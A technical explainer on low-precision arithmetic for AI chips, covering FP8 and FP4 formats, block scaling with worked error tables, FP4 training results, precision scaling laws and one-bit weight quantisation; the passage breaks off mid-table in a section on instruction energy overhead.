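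Data delivery also limits the gain. Wires that carry one 16-bit number per clock cycle can carry two 8-bit numbers or four 4-bit numbers, so each halving of the bit width only doubles the supply of operands. On the A100, for example, TF32 is rated at half the speed of FP16, even though both formats have 11-bit significands and need multipliers of the same size. TF32 values occupy 32 bits in memory, twice as many as FP16 values.

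Shorter numbers don't automatically run faster, even when the wires have room for them. Google's TPU v4 had the same peak speed in INT8 as in BF16 because each cell of its matrix unit still did one multiplication per clock cycle. To double the INT8 rate, designers have to add a second 8-bit multiplier and a three-input adder to each cell. In michalpitr's design, this made the cell only a little over 20% larger.

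A two-to-one ratio is thus a natural and common compromise. A test chip that Dally describes does 1,024 four-bit or 512 eight-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) assumes the same ratio in its hardware model to match the rate at which data can arrive.

NVIDIA's B300 chip, also called Blackwell Ultra, is an exception because its dense FP4 rating is three times its dense FP8 rating. The original Blackwell had the usual ratio of two, according to NVIDIA's figures. NVIDIA's page for the *DGX B300*, a server with eight B300 chips, lists 108 PFLOPS for dense FP4 and 72 for FP8. The FP8 figure appears to be a sparse rating, which would make the dense rating 36 PFLOPS and the ratio three.

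Both Blackwell versions have the same number of transistors and use the same manufacturing process, so the extra FP4 speed did not come from smaller transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that Nvidia sacrificed INT8 and FP64 performance to get it, with the INT8 rate falling from 4.5 to 0.3 PFLOPS. The power limit also rose, from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. An FP4 multiplier needs only a quarter as many one-bit products as an FP8 one, so the square rule allows FP4 to run up to four times as fast as FP8. To go beyond twice as fast, though, the designers have to widen the wires or use each delivered number more often.

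On Rubin, FP4 is again twice as fast as FP8, but FP8 is now 4.4 times as fast as FP16. The doubling rule is therefore only a rough guide to any one step. Two doublings would make FP4 four times as fast as FP16, but it is rated at six times as fast on Blackwell Ultra and almost nine times as fast on Rubin.

### The formats from FP16 to FP8

NVIDIA's ordinary arithmetic cores gained FP16 support in 2016 with the Pascal generation, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In 2017, the Volta generation introduced matrix units that multiplied FP16 numbers and could add the products in FP32. Because FP16 has a small range, it can round very small corrections to the weights to zero during training. Developers usually prevent this with loss scaling, which multiplies the values by a large constant during the calculation and divides it out afterwards.

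**BF16** avoids the problem by keeping FP32's range, but it has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16. Google's second TPU was the first hardware to support it. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that Google's software was already storing FP32 numbers in 16 bits by cutting off the lower half. His team realised that the chip could multiply these shortened numbers directly, keep every bit of the product and add in FP32. This would give the same results as the existing software with much smaller multipliers. NVIDIA adopted BF16 in its Ampere generation of 2020.

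**TF32** also arrived with Ampere. Programs can leave their data in FP32, and the matrix units drop the last 13 mantissa bits. This reduces the hardware needed for multiplication but saves no memory.

**FP8** came with the Hopper generation in 2022 and has two versions. E4M3 is more precise, but its maximum is 448. E5M2 reaches 57,344, close to FP16's maximum, but can represent only four values that are at least 1 and less than 2: 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

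MXFP4 and NVFP4 followed in 2024 with Blackwell. Both use the same four-bit values and rely on block scaling to make up for their tiny range.

### Block scaling, step by step

FP4 can represent zero and the magnitudes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a tiny ruler with fifteen marks. The largest mark is only 12 times the smallest above zero, and the numbers in a neural network often vary by much more. Block scaling stretches or shrinks the ruler separately for each small group of numbers.

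NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. In outline it is:

1. Take a block of neighbouring numbers, 32 for MXFP4 or 16 for NVFP4, and find the largest magnitude.
2. Divide this by 6, the largest FP4 value, to get the ideal scale.
3. Round the scale so that it fits into eight bits. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, while NVFP4 uses the much finer steps of E4M3.
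4. Divide every number in the block by the rounded scale and round the result to the nearest FP4 value.
5. Store the four-bit values and the scale.

NVFP4 also has one FP32 scale for the whole matrix, which keeps the block scales within the range of E4M3. In the example below, the FP32 scale is 1.

If 15 of the 16 numbers in a block are no larger than 0.75 and the other is 7.5, the ideal scale is 7.5 / 6 = 1.25. NVFP4 can store this scale exactly in E4M3, but the nearest scales available in MXFP4 are 1 and 2. A scale of 1 would cut the outlier to 6, so NVIDIA's method rounds up to 2. (An MXFP4 block would contain 16 more numbers, and this example assumes that none exceeds 7.5.) If one of the smaller numbers is 0.52, NVFP4 divides it by 1.25 to get 0.416, which rounds to 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the scale gives 0.625, an error of 0.105.

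The last two columns give the result if the outlier were 0.5 instead of 7.5. Both formats would then use a scale of 0.125.

| Original | NVFP4, scale 1.25 | Error | MXFP4, scale 2 | Error | No outlier, scale 0.125 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.295 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.045 |
| −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.0625 | 0.0175 |
| 0.52 | 0.625 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
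| 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.1875 | 0.0175 |
| −0.75 | −0.625 | 0.125 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| −0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.43 | 0.625 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| **7.5** | 7.5 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0 |
| −0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.125 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| −0.35 | −0.625 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.375 | 0.025 |
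| 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.0275 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| −0.47 | −0.625 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.66 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The 15 ordinary numbers have an average magnitude of 0.34. Their average error is 0.03 without the outlier, but rises to 0.15 in NVFP4 and 0.27 in MXFP4 when the outlier is included. NVFP4 rounds seven of them to zero, and MXFP4 rounds eleven to zero. MXFP4 also never uses the mark at 6 here, because 7.5 / 2 rounds to 4. In the worst case, the largest number lands just above 3 after scaling, and both the 4 and the 6 go unused.

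NVFP4's smaller blocks also reduce these errors, since an outlier affects 15 neighbours instead of 31. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), researchers at Meta cut the block size from 32 to 16, and the share of activations (a network's intermediate results) that became zero fell from 20% to 13%. Whether a model still works well despite such errors depends on the model and its training.

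### What the scales cost

Each scale takes up eight bits, so a four-bit format needs slightly more than four bits per number:

- MXFP4: (32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 136 / 32 = 4.25 bits
- NVFP4: (16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 72 / 16 = 4.5 bits

NVFP4's extra scale for the whole matrix adds almost no memory, because thousands or millions of numbers share it. Once all of NVFP4's scales are counted, plain FP8 takes up 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4, rather than twice as much.

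Applying the scales also requires circuitry. For each pair of blocks, the matrix unit multiplies the four-bit values, sums the products, applies both scales and adds the result to the running total. MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so applying them only requires adding exponents, while NVFP4's fractional scales require multiplication.

The circuitry that handles the scales remains when the values themselves get shorter, and estimates of its size differ considerably. In Meta's model of a tensor core, reducing the block size from 32 to 16 adds 2% to the area, and replacing power-of-two scales with E4M3 scales adds another 12.6%. *M2XFP* (2026) reports that an NVFP4 processing tile is only 2.3% larger than an MXFP4 one, while Zhao and colleagues find that the scale multiplier can account for up to 36% of a multiply-add unit. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the designs differ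 and the percentages include different amounts of surrounding circuitry.

### At most two halvings left

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. One bit can represent only two values, such as −1 and +1. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that shorter numbers could keep bringing improvements as they have. Even if models tolerated one-bit numbers, the last two halvings would yield less than the fourfold gain that the doubling rule suggests.

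The scales already prevent a fourfold saving in memory. This table assumes that they stay at eight bits each:

| Bits per value | With blocks of 16 | Saving per step | With blocks of 32 | Saving per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 bits | – | 4.25 bits | – |
| 2 | 2.5 bits | 1.8× | 2.25 bits | 1.9× |
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 1.7× | 1.25 bits | 1.8× |

Together, the two steps reduce the bits per number by a factor of 3 with blocks of 16 and 3.4 with blocks of 32. Shorter formats may need smaller blocks, as the change from MXFP4 to NVFP4 suggests. With blocks of eight, a one-bit format would take up two bits per number, only 2.25 times fewer than NVFP4.

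The largest reduction in arithmetic hardware has already been made. An FP4 multiplier forms 4 one-bit products, compared with 576 in an FP32 multiplier, so little remains to remove. The adder will not shrink nearly as much. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the width of the accumulator in their design, which keeps its running total in BF16. With E4M3 scales, the formula gives 57 bits for FP8, 29 for FP4, and 23 for both a two-bit format with the values −1, 0 and 1 and a one-bit format. In each case, 18 of the bits serve the scales and the running total, however many bits each input has. This fixed part is probably larger in NVIDIA's matrix units, which produce their totals in FP32, a format with a longer significand than BF16.

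Going from eight bits to four already saved less than the multiplier alone would suggest. In the same study, the FP4 design draws 38.3 milliwatts, 41% less than the 64.5 for FP8, but it covers 0.606 square millimetres, only 14% less than the 0.708 for FP8.

Some work also stays in longer formats. Linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and in NVIDIA's trial of NVFP4 training, 16% of them remained in BF16. On the GB300, FP4 runs six times as fast as BF16. If all the linear layers were the same size and ran at full utilisation, the mixture would take 0.84 / 6 + 0.16 = 0.30 of the time needed with BF16 alone, a speedup of 3.3. If halving the number of bits twice more doubled the speed of the low-precision part each time, the total would fall to 0.84 / 24 + 0.16 = 0.195, so a fourfold improvement in peak throughput would make these layers only about 1.5 times as fast. Developers could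 do better by using FP8 for the sensitive layers or by leaving fewer of them in BF16, and NVIDIA's tests suggest that fewer would have been enough.

Converting the numbers also takes time. The weights of a finished model need converting only once, but the activations change with every input. Huang and colleagues warn that running the conversion as a separate step adds another round trip through HBM, which can reduce the gain from FP4, especially in small layers. Programmers can avoid much of this by merging the conversion with the matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's training method still needs an extra pass through memory, because the chip has to find the largest number in the matrix to set NVFP4's matrix-wide scale before it can convert any of the numbers. That pass reads the original 16- or 32-bit values, so it would take just as long if the final format had two bits or one.

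## How few bits models can tolerate

Hardware designers could halve the number of bits twice more after FP4, but shorter numbers only help if models work well with them. The FP4 training runs with the best results keep about 15% of the network in 16 bits, and their losses still end up slightly higher than those of 16-bit training. Trained models tolerate lower precision than training does, and some work well with one bit per weight, but on current chips this saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic. Arithmetic formats will therefore probably stop shrinking near four bits, while formats for storing weights can go lower.

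### Why gradients need more care than weights

Quantisation converts numbers to a shorter format. In training, each linear layer performs three matrix multiplications for every batch of text. The forward pass multiplies the activations by the weights. The backward pass works with gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a given number in the network changed. It multiplies the gradients by the weights to get the gradients for the previous layer, and by the activations to find how each weight should change. In full FP4 training, the chip quantises the inputs to all three multiplications.

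Rounding the weights does limited harm because training can compensate for it. The model makes its predictions with the rounded weights, so updates push the weights towards values that work well after rounding. The chip keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and applies the updates to that copy, because a single update is usually far too small to move a weight from one FP4 value to the next.

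Gradients are harder to round because training uses them to correct the model's errors. If rounding shifts them in the same direction at every step, the rounding errors add up. Suppose a gradient is 0.1 at every step, after scaling. The nearest FP4 value is 0, so the weight never moves, even though the gradients should add up to 100 after 1,000 steps.

**Stochastic rounding** solves this problem by rounding up or down at random. The value 0.1 lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5, so the chip rounds it up to 0.5 with a probability of 20% and down to 0 with a probability of 80%. The average is exactly 0.1, and after 1,000 steps the total is typically within about 6 of the correct 100. However, stochastic rounding adds noise at each step, with an average squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for always rounding to 0. This noise largely cancels out over many updates, but in the forward pass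 it makes each prediction less accurate. NVIDIA therefore rounds weights and activations to the nearest value and uses stochastic rounding only for gradients.

**Random Hadamard transforms** deal with outliers, which force a whole block of numbers to share a coarse scale. The transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them, which spreads a large value over the group. With the four numbers 8, 1, 2 and 1, it works like this:

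```
(8 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 2 = 6
(8 − 1 + 2 − 1) / 2 = 4
(8 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 2 = 3
(8 − 1 − 2 + 1) / 2 = 3
```

The new numbers 6, 4, 3 and 3 are all exact FP4 values. Without the transform, the block would need a scale of 8 / 6 = 1.33, and each 1 would land halfway between two FP4 values. (Most real cases work out less neatly.)

The transform doesn't change the result of a matrix multiplication if the chip applies it to both inputs. Multiplying the original numbers by a second group, 1, 2, 0 and 1, and adding the products gives 8 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 11. The transform turns the second group into 2, −1, 1 and 0, and multiplying the two transformed groups gives 12 − 4 + 3 + 0, which is also 11. "Random" refers to flipping some signs at random beforehand, which makes regular patterns of outliers less likely to survive the transform.

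These techniques work well enough that the forward pass becomes the larger source of error. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 430 million parameters (mostly weights) on 12.8 billion tokens, with different parts of the computation in NVFP4. They compared the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Quantising only the backward pass raised the loss by 0.72% with stochastic rounding alone and by 0.32% with Hadamard transforms as well. Quantising only the forward pass raised it by 0.94 to 1.22%.

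### Training runs in FP8 and FP4

FP8 training is already established. In 2025, NVIDIA described it as widely adopted. For its own FP8 comparison run, the company followed the methods used for two released models, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, from September 2025, reports the longest of the FP4 tests. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The model combines ordinary attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. In the NVFP4 run, NVIDIA kept the sensitive linear layers in BF16, and attention, embeddings and the output layer in 16 or 32 bits.

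For most of the run, the loss in NVFP4 was less than 1% above the loss in FP8. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% towards the end, when the training program reduces the size of the updates. The benchmark scores were mostly close:

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
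| Common sense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Programming, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise caused the lower programming score. Its researchers also resumed training from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed one technique at a time. The loss got worse when they removed stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms, or the scaling method that gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. Switching to BF16 for the final phase reduced the gap, so a developer could do most of the training in FP4 and finish in a higher-precision format.

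In the same study, NVIDIA compared the two FP4 formats on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to close this gap of about one percentage point.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) tried to improve the method. They trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. One was a dense model of 8 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model of about 30 billion parameters, which uses about 3 billion for each token. Their "Mosaic" recipe combines several techniques from earlier work, including a less noisy alternative to stochastic rounding and a choice between two scales for each block.

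With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the Mosaic runs ended with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training for the dense model and less than 0.81% above for the mixture of experts. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The improvement is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which differed by at most 0.06% in training loss, but it did not consistently improve benchmark scores.

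When the researchers quantised every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the improved recipe. The loss rose instead of continuing to fall. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that FP4 can't represent some of the numbers well enough, and that reducing rounding errors elsewhere doesn't help. If a few layers already need more than four bits, a two-bit format would probably have to keep many more layers at higher precision.

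The failure also shows why short experiments can mislead. A close variant of the recipe, with no layers kept in high precision, had worked in short runs on small models. In the new tests, some of the weaker recipes looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

### How much time FP4 training saves

Chips' rated speed in FP4 is four to six times their rated speed in BF16, but FP4 speeds up a complete training run by much less. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured training speed for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and trained them on up to 160 billion tokens. The first two FP4 rows show results with Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's standard software for low-precision training. The last shows results with Hu's own programs, which merge number conversion with neighbouring steps.

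| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| NVFP4 | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

The fastest recipe also has the largest loss gap. In NVIDIA's comparison of FP4 formats, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.87% would take 1.36^0.87 = 1.31 times as many tokens, and closing a gap of 2.11% would take 1.91 times as many. The extra training would use up most of the time saved by the 1.44-fold and 1.98-fold speedups, respectively. This is only a rough guide, because the 36% figure comes from a different model and a longer run, and a higher loss does not always mean worse benchmark results.

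Larger models may benefit more because conversions and other overhead take a smaller share of the time when matrix multiplications are bigger. Huang and colleagues report that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was about 1.9 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8.

### Scaling laws that include precision

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and use it to plan large ones. In the usual form, the loss is the sum of a fixed minimum E, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and a term that shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows.

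Kumar and colleagues (2025) extended this to low-precision training by treating lost bits as lost parameters. Kim and colleagues give their law as:

L = A × N_eff^−α + B × D^−β + E, where N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. With many bits, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so nearly all of the model's parameters are effective. With few bits, the model behaves like a smaller one. Under this law, a larger model can always make up for lower precision, and the same number of bits gives the largest number of effective parameters at any budget.

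Kim and colleagues, at Seoul National University and Amazon, add errors that remain however large the model or the dataset becomes:

L = [A × (ρ_N × N)^−α + B × (ρ_D × D)^−β]^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are the shares of the parameters and training data that remain effective after rounding, and ε_f and ε_b are the persistent errors from the forward and backward passes.

The researchers illustrate persistent error with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25, on an imaginary chip that rounds it to a whole number. The best whole number is 0, but while the rounded weight is 0, each update pushes the underlying weight up until it rounds to 1. The next update pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, so its average loss stays 1/8 above the best possible loss.

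They fitted the law to 375 runs with models of up to 0.9 billion parameters. The table shows one set of fitted values, for their best NVFP4 backward-pass technique.

| | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective share of parameters, ρ_N | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| Effective share of data, ρ_D | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Persistent error, forward pass, ε_f | 0.0021 | 0.0151 |
| Persistent error, backward pass, ε_b | 0.0004 | 0.0076 |

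(MXFP8 is FP8 with block scaling.)

The evidence for a persistent forward error is fairly strong. Removing the forward term from the law made its average squared error in predicting new runs about three times as large. Removing the backward term increased that prediction error by only 9%, so the data provide much weaker evidence about whether the backward error persists.

### Where FP4 stops paying

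Whether the persistent error matters depends on how much FP4's speed can lower the loss by allowing more training. Kim and colleagues assume that matrix multiplications run 1.8 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16, and 3 times as fast in NVFP4. The same budget then allows 1.67 times as much training in FP4 as in FP8. With their fitted constants, the part of the loss above the minimum E is roughly proportional to the amount of training raised to the power −0.24, so 1.67 times as much training removes about 12% of it.

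For a small model whose loss is 0.70 above the minimum, the extra training removes 12% of that gap, or 0.08, far more than the roughly 0.02 of persistent error added by using NVFP4 instead of MXFP8. For a model only 0.10 above the minimum, the extra training removes 0.012, so FP8 gives the better result. The break-even point in this simplified calculation is about 0.17. If FP4 ran three times as fast as FP8, as its rating on Blackwell Ultra suggests, the break-even point would fall to about 0.09. Faster FP4 hardware would thus make FP4 the better choice for some models closer to the minimum, but FP8 would still be better below the new break-even point.

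In the full calculation, FP8 becomes a better choice than FP4 for the forward pass at a training budget of about 10²⁰ operations, and for both passes at about 5 × 10²². (These budgets count the operations that the same computing time would allow in BF16.) The backward pass can use FP4 up to a larger budget because it performs two thirds of the operations and its persistent error is only half as large as the forward pass's. Between the two thresholds, the best choice is a mixture of the two formats, with more blocks in FP8 as the budget grows.

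Training NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 2.4 × 10²³ in BF16 equivalents if FP4 is three times as fast. The BF16-equivalent figure is about five times the upper threshold, so FP8 would have been the better choice under the law. But the threshold is about 300 times the compute budget of the largest run used to derive the law, and an error in the small persistent terms would change the threshold a lot. NVIDIA's result supports the law somewhat, because the loss gap did not close over 10 trillion tokens, but one model is not enough to confirm the threshold.

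### Does low precision impose a limit on accuracy?

A persistent error would limit how good a model trained in FP4 can become. In *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, Wang and Mahoney (2026) show mathematically that low precision need not impose this limit. They study a simple linear model with stochastic rounding and average its weights over all of training. If the model's width and the training time grow together in the right proportion, its error approaches zero even with a fixed number of bits.

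Rounding can still make progress much slower. The table uses their formulas with constants from their simulations. In those simulations, the error with exact arithmetic falls with the sixth root of the amount of computing.

| Which calculations use rounded numbers | Error shrinks with computing F as | Computing needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | F^(−1/6) | 64× |
| Forward only | F^(−1/6) | 64× |
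| Backward only | F^(−1/7) | 128× |
| Both | F^(−1/8) | 256× |

To match exact arithmetic, larger models need more bits, but the number grows slowly. With the same constants, the backward pass needs at least one more mantissa bit for every 16-fold increase in width, and the two passes together need one more for every fourfold increase. In practice, this agrees with the law of Kim and colleagues, since both suggest that larger training runs should use more bits.

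Whether there is a limit also depends on what the chip rounds. Wang and Mahoney round only the inputs to the trained layer, and their number format has an unlimited exponent, so values never become too large or too small to represent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study a similar model but also round the weights, training data and gradients. They prove that this adds an error that remains and makes the training data less effective. Floating-point rounding preserves the model's effective size, whereas integer rounding reduces it. That would explain why Kumar and colleagues, who studied integer formats, found that low precision acts like a loss of parameters. Real FP4 training rounds weights, activations and gradients, so it is closer to what Zhang and colleagues studied, although a linear model leaves out much of what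 happens in a language model.

### Quantising a finished model

Inference tolerates lower precision than training because it needs only the forward pass, and rounding errors can't build up over successive updates. Developers can quantise a model after training, without changing how they train it. According to Huang and colleagues, converting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its score from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro and from 81 to 80 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91, which is probably noise.

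Research on "k-bit" scaling laws aims to find the number of bits per weight, k, that gives the best model for a fixed amount of memory. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) tested already trained models at 3 to 8 bits per weight and found that 4 bits was almost always best. Above 4 bits, the extra memory would have been better used for a larger model, while at 3 bits the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of having more parameters.

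This optimum applies to models that had no chance to adapt to rounding. It can also change with the amount of training, as Kumar and colleagues found for quantisation after training. In their law, it adds the following to the loss:

C × D^a × N^−b × e^(−P/c)

The letters other than D, N and P are again fitted constants. The penalty falls quickly with more bits and is smaller for larger models, but it grows with the number of training tokens, so past a certain point more training can make the quantised model worse.

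Developers can avoid much of this damage with quantisation-aware training, in which the model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the updates go to a full-precision copy. This doesn't speed up training, because the multiplications usually still run in a longer format, but the finished model works with short weights. Huang and colleagues describe two large released models that use this method. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has over 90% of its parameters in MXFP4, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses FP4 for its expert weights and part of its attention mechanism, and FP8 for most of the rest. Both are good evidence that four-bit weights work for leading models, but they don't show that developers can do all the arithmetic of training in four bits.

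The KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, also tolerates short formats. Huang and colleagues report that storing it in NVFP4 takes about half as much memory as FP8 and reduces accuracy by less than 1%. They also describe methods that use as few as about three bits for language models and two for video models. The attention calculation is more sensitive to rounding because it produces many values close to zero. In one FP4 method, direct rounding produced attention weights only 93.3% similar to the originals, and an additional scaling step raised this to 99.5%.

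### Training models for one-bit and two-bit weights

With quantisation-aware training, developers can go below four bits per weight, to as low as one. Ternary weights, with the values −1, 0 and 1, take up at least 1.58 bits each, because 2^1.58 is about 3. Chips usually store each one in two bits.

In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and other Apple researchers (2026) carried out 757 training runs that began in full precision and then switched to weights rounded to one, two, four or six bits. Models with four or six bits came close to full-precision quality, while those with one or two bits were noticeably worse. Larger models tolerated fewer bits. The timing of the switch mattered most for one-bit weights. In the extreme case, choosing it well gave the same loss with about half the computing needed when the rounded phase was fixed at 10% of training.

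In an Apple study, Dremov and colleagues find that the best number of bits for a fixed amount of memory falls as the training budget grows. Kim and colleagues find that larger budgets call for more bits. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues look for the best use of a training budget and let the model become as large as necessary, while Dremov and colleagues limit the memory the finished model can occupy. Under that limit, a model with many low-precision weights would see too little text if the budget were small. With a large budget, a small model stops improving, so it becomes worth using fewer bits per weight to make room for more parameters.

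In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) at the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the British chip company Graphcore tested this trade-off down to one bit. They trained three models on 150 billion tokens of text each, and each model needs about 7.8 gigabytes for its weights. The low-bit models store weights in blocks of 64, and each block has a 16-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. A statistical method sets the possible weight values, placing them where the original weights cluster.

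| | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters | 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight, with scales | 16 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on every benchmark. Going from four bits to one brought a much smaller improvement than going from 16 to four, and the one-bit model did slightly worse than the four-bit one on some tests, including school mathematics.

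The scaling law in the same study gives similar results. It estimates the effective number of parameters as N × (1 − e^(−P/3.32)), where N is the actual number of parameters and P is the number of bits per parameter. This is about 4.0 billion for the 16-bit model, 8.7 billion for the four-bit one and 9.7 billion for the one-bit one. The study also uses the law to argue that the fewest workable bits are always best for a fixed amount of memory. But a formula of this form gives that answer whatever the fitted constants, because effective capacity per bit always rises as the number of bits falls, so the benchmark results are better evidence.

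The comparison also leaves out the computing needed for training. On the same amount of text, the one-bit model takes about eight times as much computing to train as the 16-bit model and 2.6 times as much as the four-bit model. This may be worthwhile for a model that has to fit on a small device, but a developer with a fixed training budget might get a better result with fewer parameters and more text.

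### What one-bit weights gain on current chips

Current AI chips have no matrix units for multiplying one-bit weights by 16-bit activations. Maskey and colleagues' software therefore stores the weights in memory in their short form and expands them to BF16 on the chip just before the multiplication. The chip does the same arithmetic as it would for weights stored in BF16 but fetches much less data from memory.

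Storing weights in fewer bits helps when loading them from memory takes most of the chip's time, as in decode with few users. On NVIDIA's L40S, a GPU for inference, multiplying a single vector by a large matrix took 175.6 microseconds with 16-bit weights, 49.5 with four-bit weights and 24.0 with one-bit weights. The multiplication was therefore about 7.3 times as fast with one-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, although one-bit weights take up only about a thirteenth of the memory.

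Serving more users at once reduces the benefit, because each weight the chip fetches takes part in more multiplications. The researchers model this by assuming that each calculation takes as long as the slower of two tasks, fetching the weights or doing the arithmetic. On the L40S, arithmetic becomes the slower task at these batch sizes, meaning the number of tokens the chip processes together:

| Bits per weight | Batch size at which arithmetic sets the speed |
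|---|---|
| 16 | about 418 |
| 4.25 | about 111 |
| 1.25 | about 32 |

The speed advantage of one-bit weights over four-bit ones shrinks between 32 and 111 tokens and is gone above that. Above 418 tokens, even 16-bit weights are just as fast. In actual tests, the speedup disappeared sooner, by a batch size of 256.

Matrix units built for one-bit weights could speed up the arithmetic too, but the activations in this design would still be 16 bits. Much of the gain from FP4 comes from shortening both inputs to each multiplication, while the successful one-bit models shorten only the weights. Without one-bit or two-bit activations, a data centre that processes hundreds of tokens at a time would mainly gain room in memory for larger models or more users.

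## Matrix units and structured sparsity

Numbers with fewer bits take less energy to multiply, but an ordinary processor spends most of its energy handling the instruction and fetching the numbers. Matrix units spread this overhead over many multiplications. The first matrix units removed most of it, and by Dally's figures, removing the rest would save less than a quarter of the remaining energy.

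### What an instruction costs

A processor runs a program as a series of instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers and add a third". Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) list the steps for each instruction, and only one of those steps is arithmetic. The processor reads the instruction, decodes it, checks whether it has to wait for an earlier result, and finds a free arithmetic unit. It then fetches the numbers from its registers (small, fast stores near the arithmetic units), moves them to the unit, does the arithmetic, and writes the result back.

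Dally puts the energy of one instruction on an ARM CPU, a general-purpose processor, at 250 picojoules. A 16-bit addition takes 0.032 picojoules, about 1/7,800 as much. Simpler processors waste less energy. Slides from MIT (2023) show that a processor for embedded devices spends 42% of its energy supplying instructions, 28% supplying data, 24% on clock and control circuits, and 6% on arithmetic.

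GPUs also have simpler control circuits than most CPUs, but Dally estimates the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 picojoules, still 20 times the energy of an FP16 multiply-add. The table shows how the overhead shrinks relative to the arithmetic when each instruction does more work.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total relative to arithmetic |
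|---|---|---|---|---|
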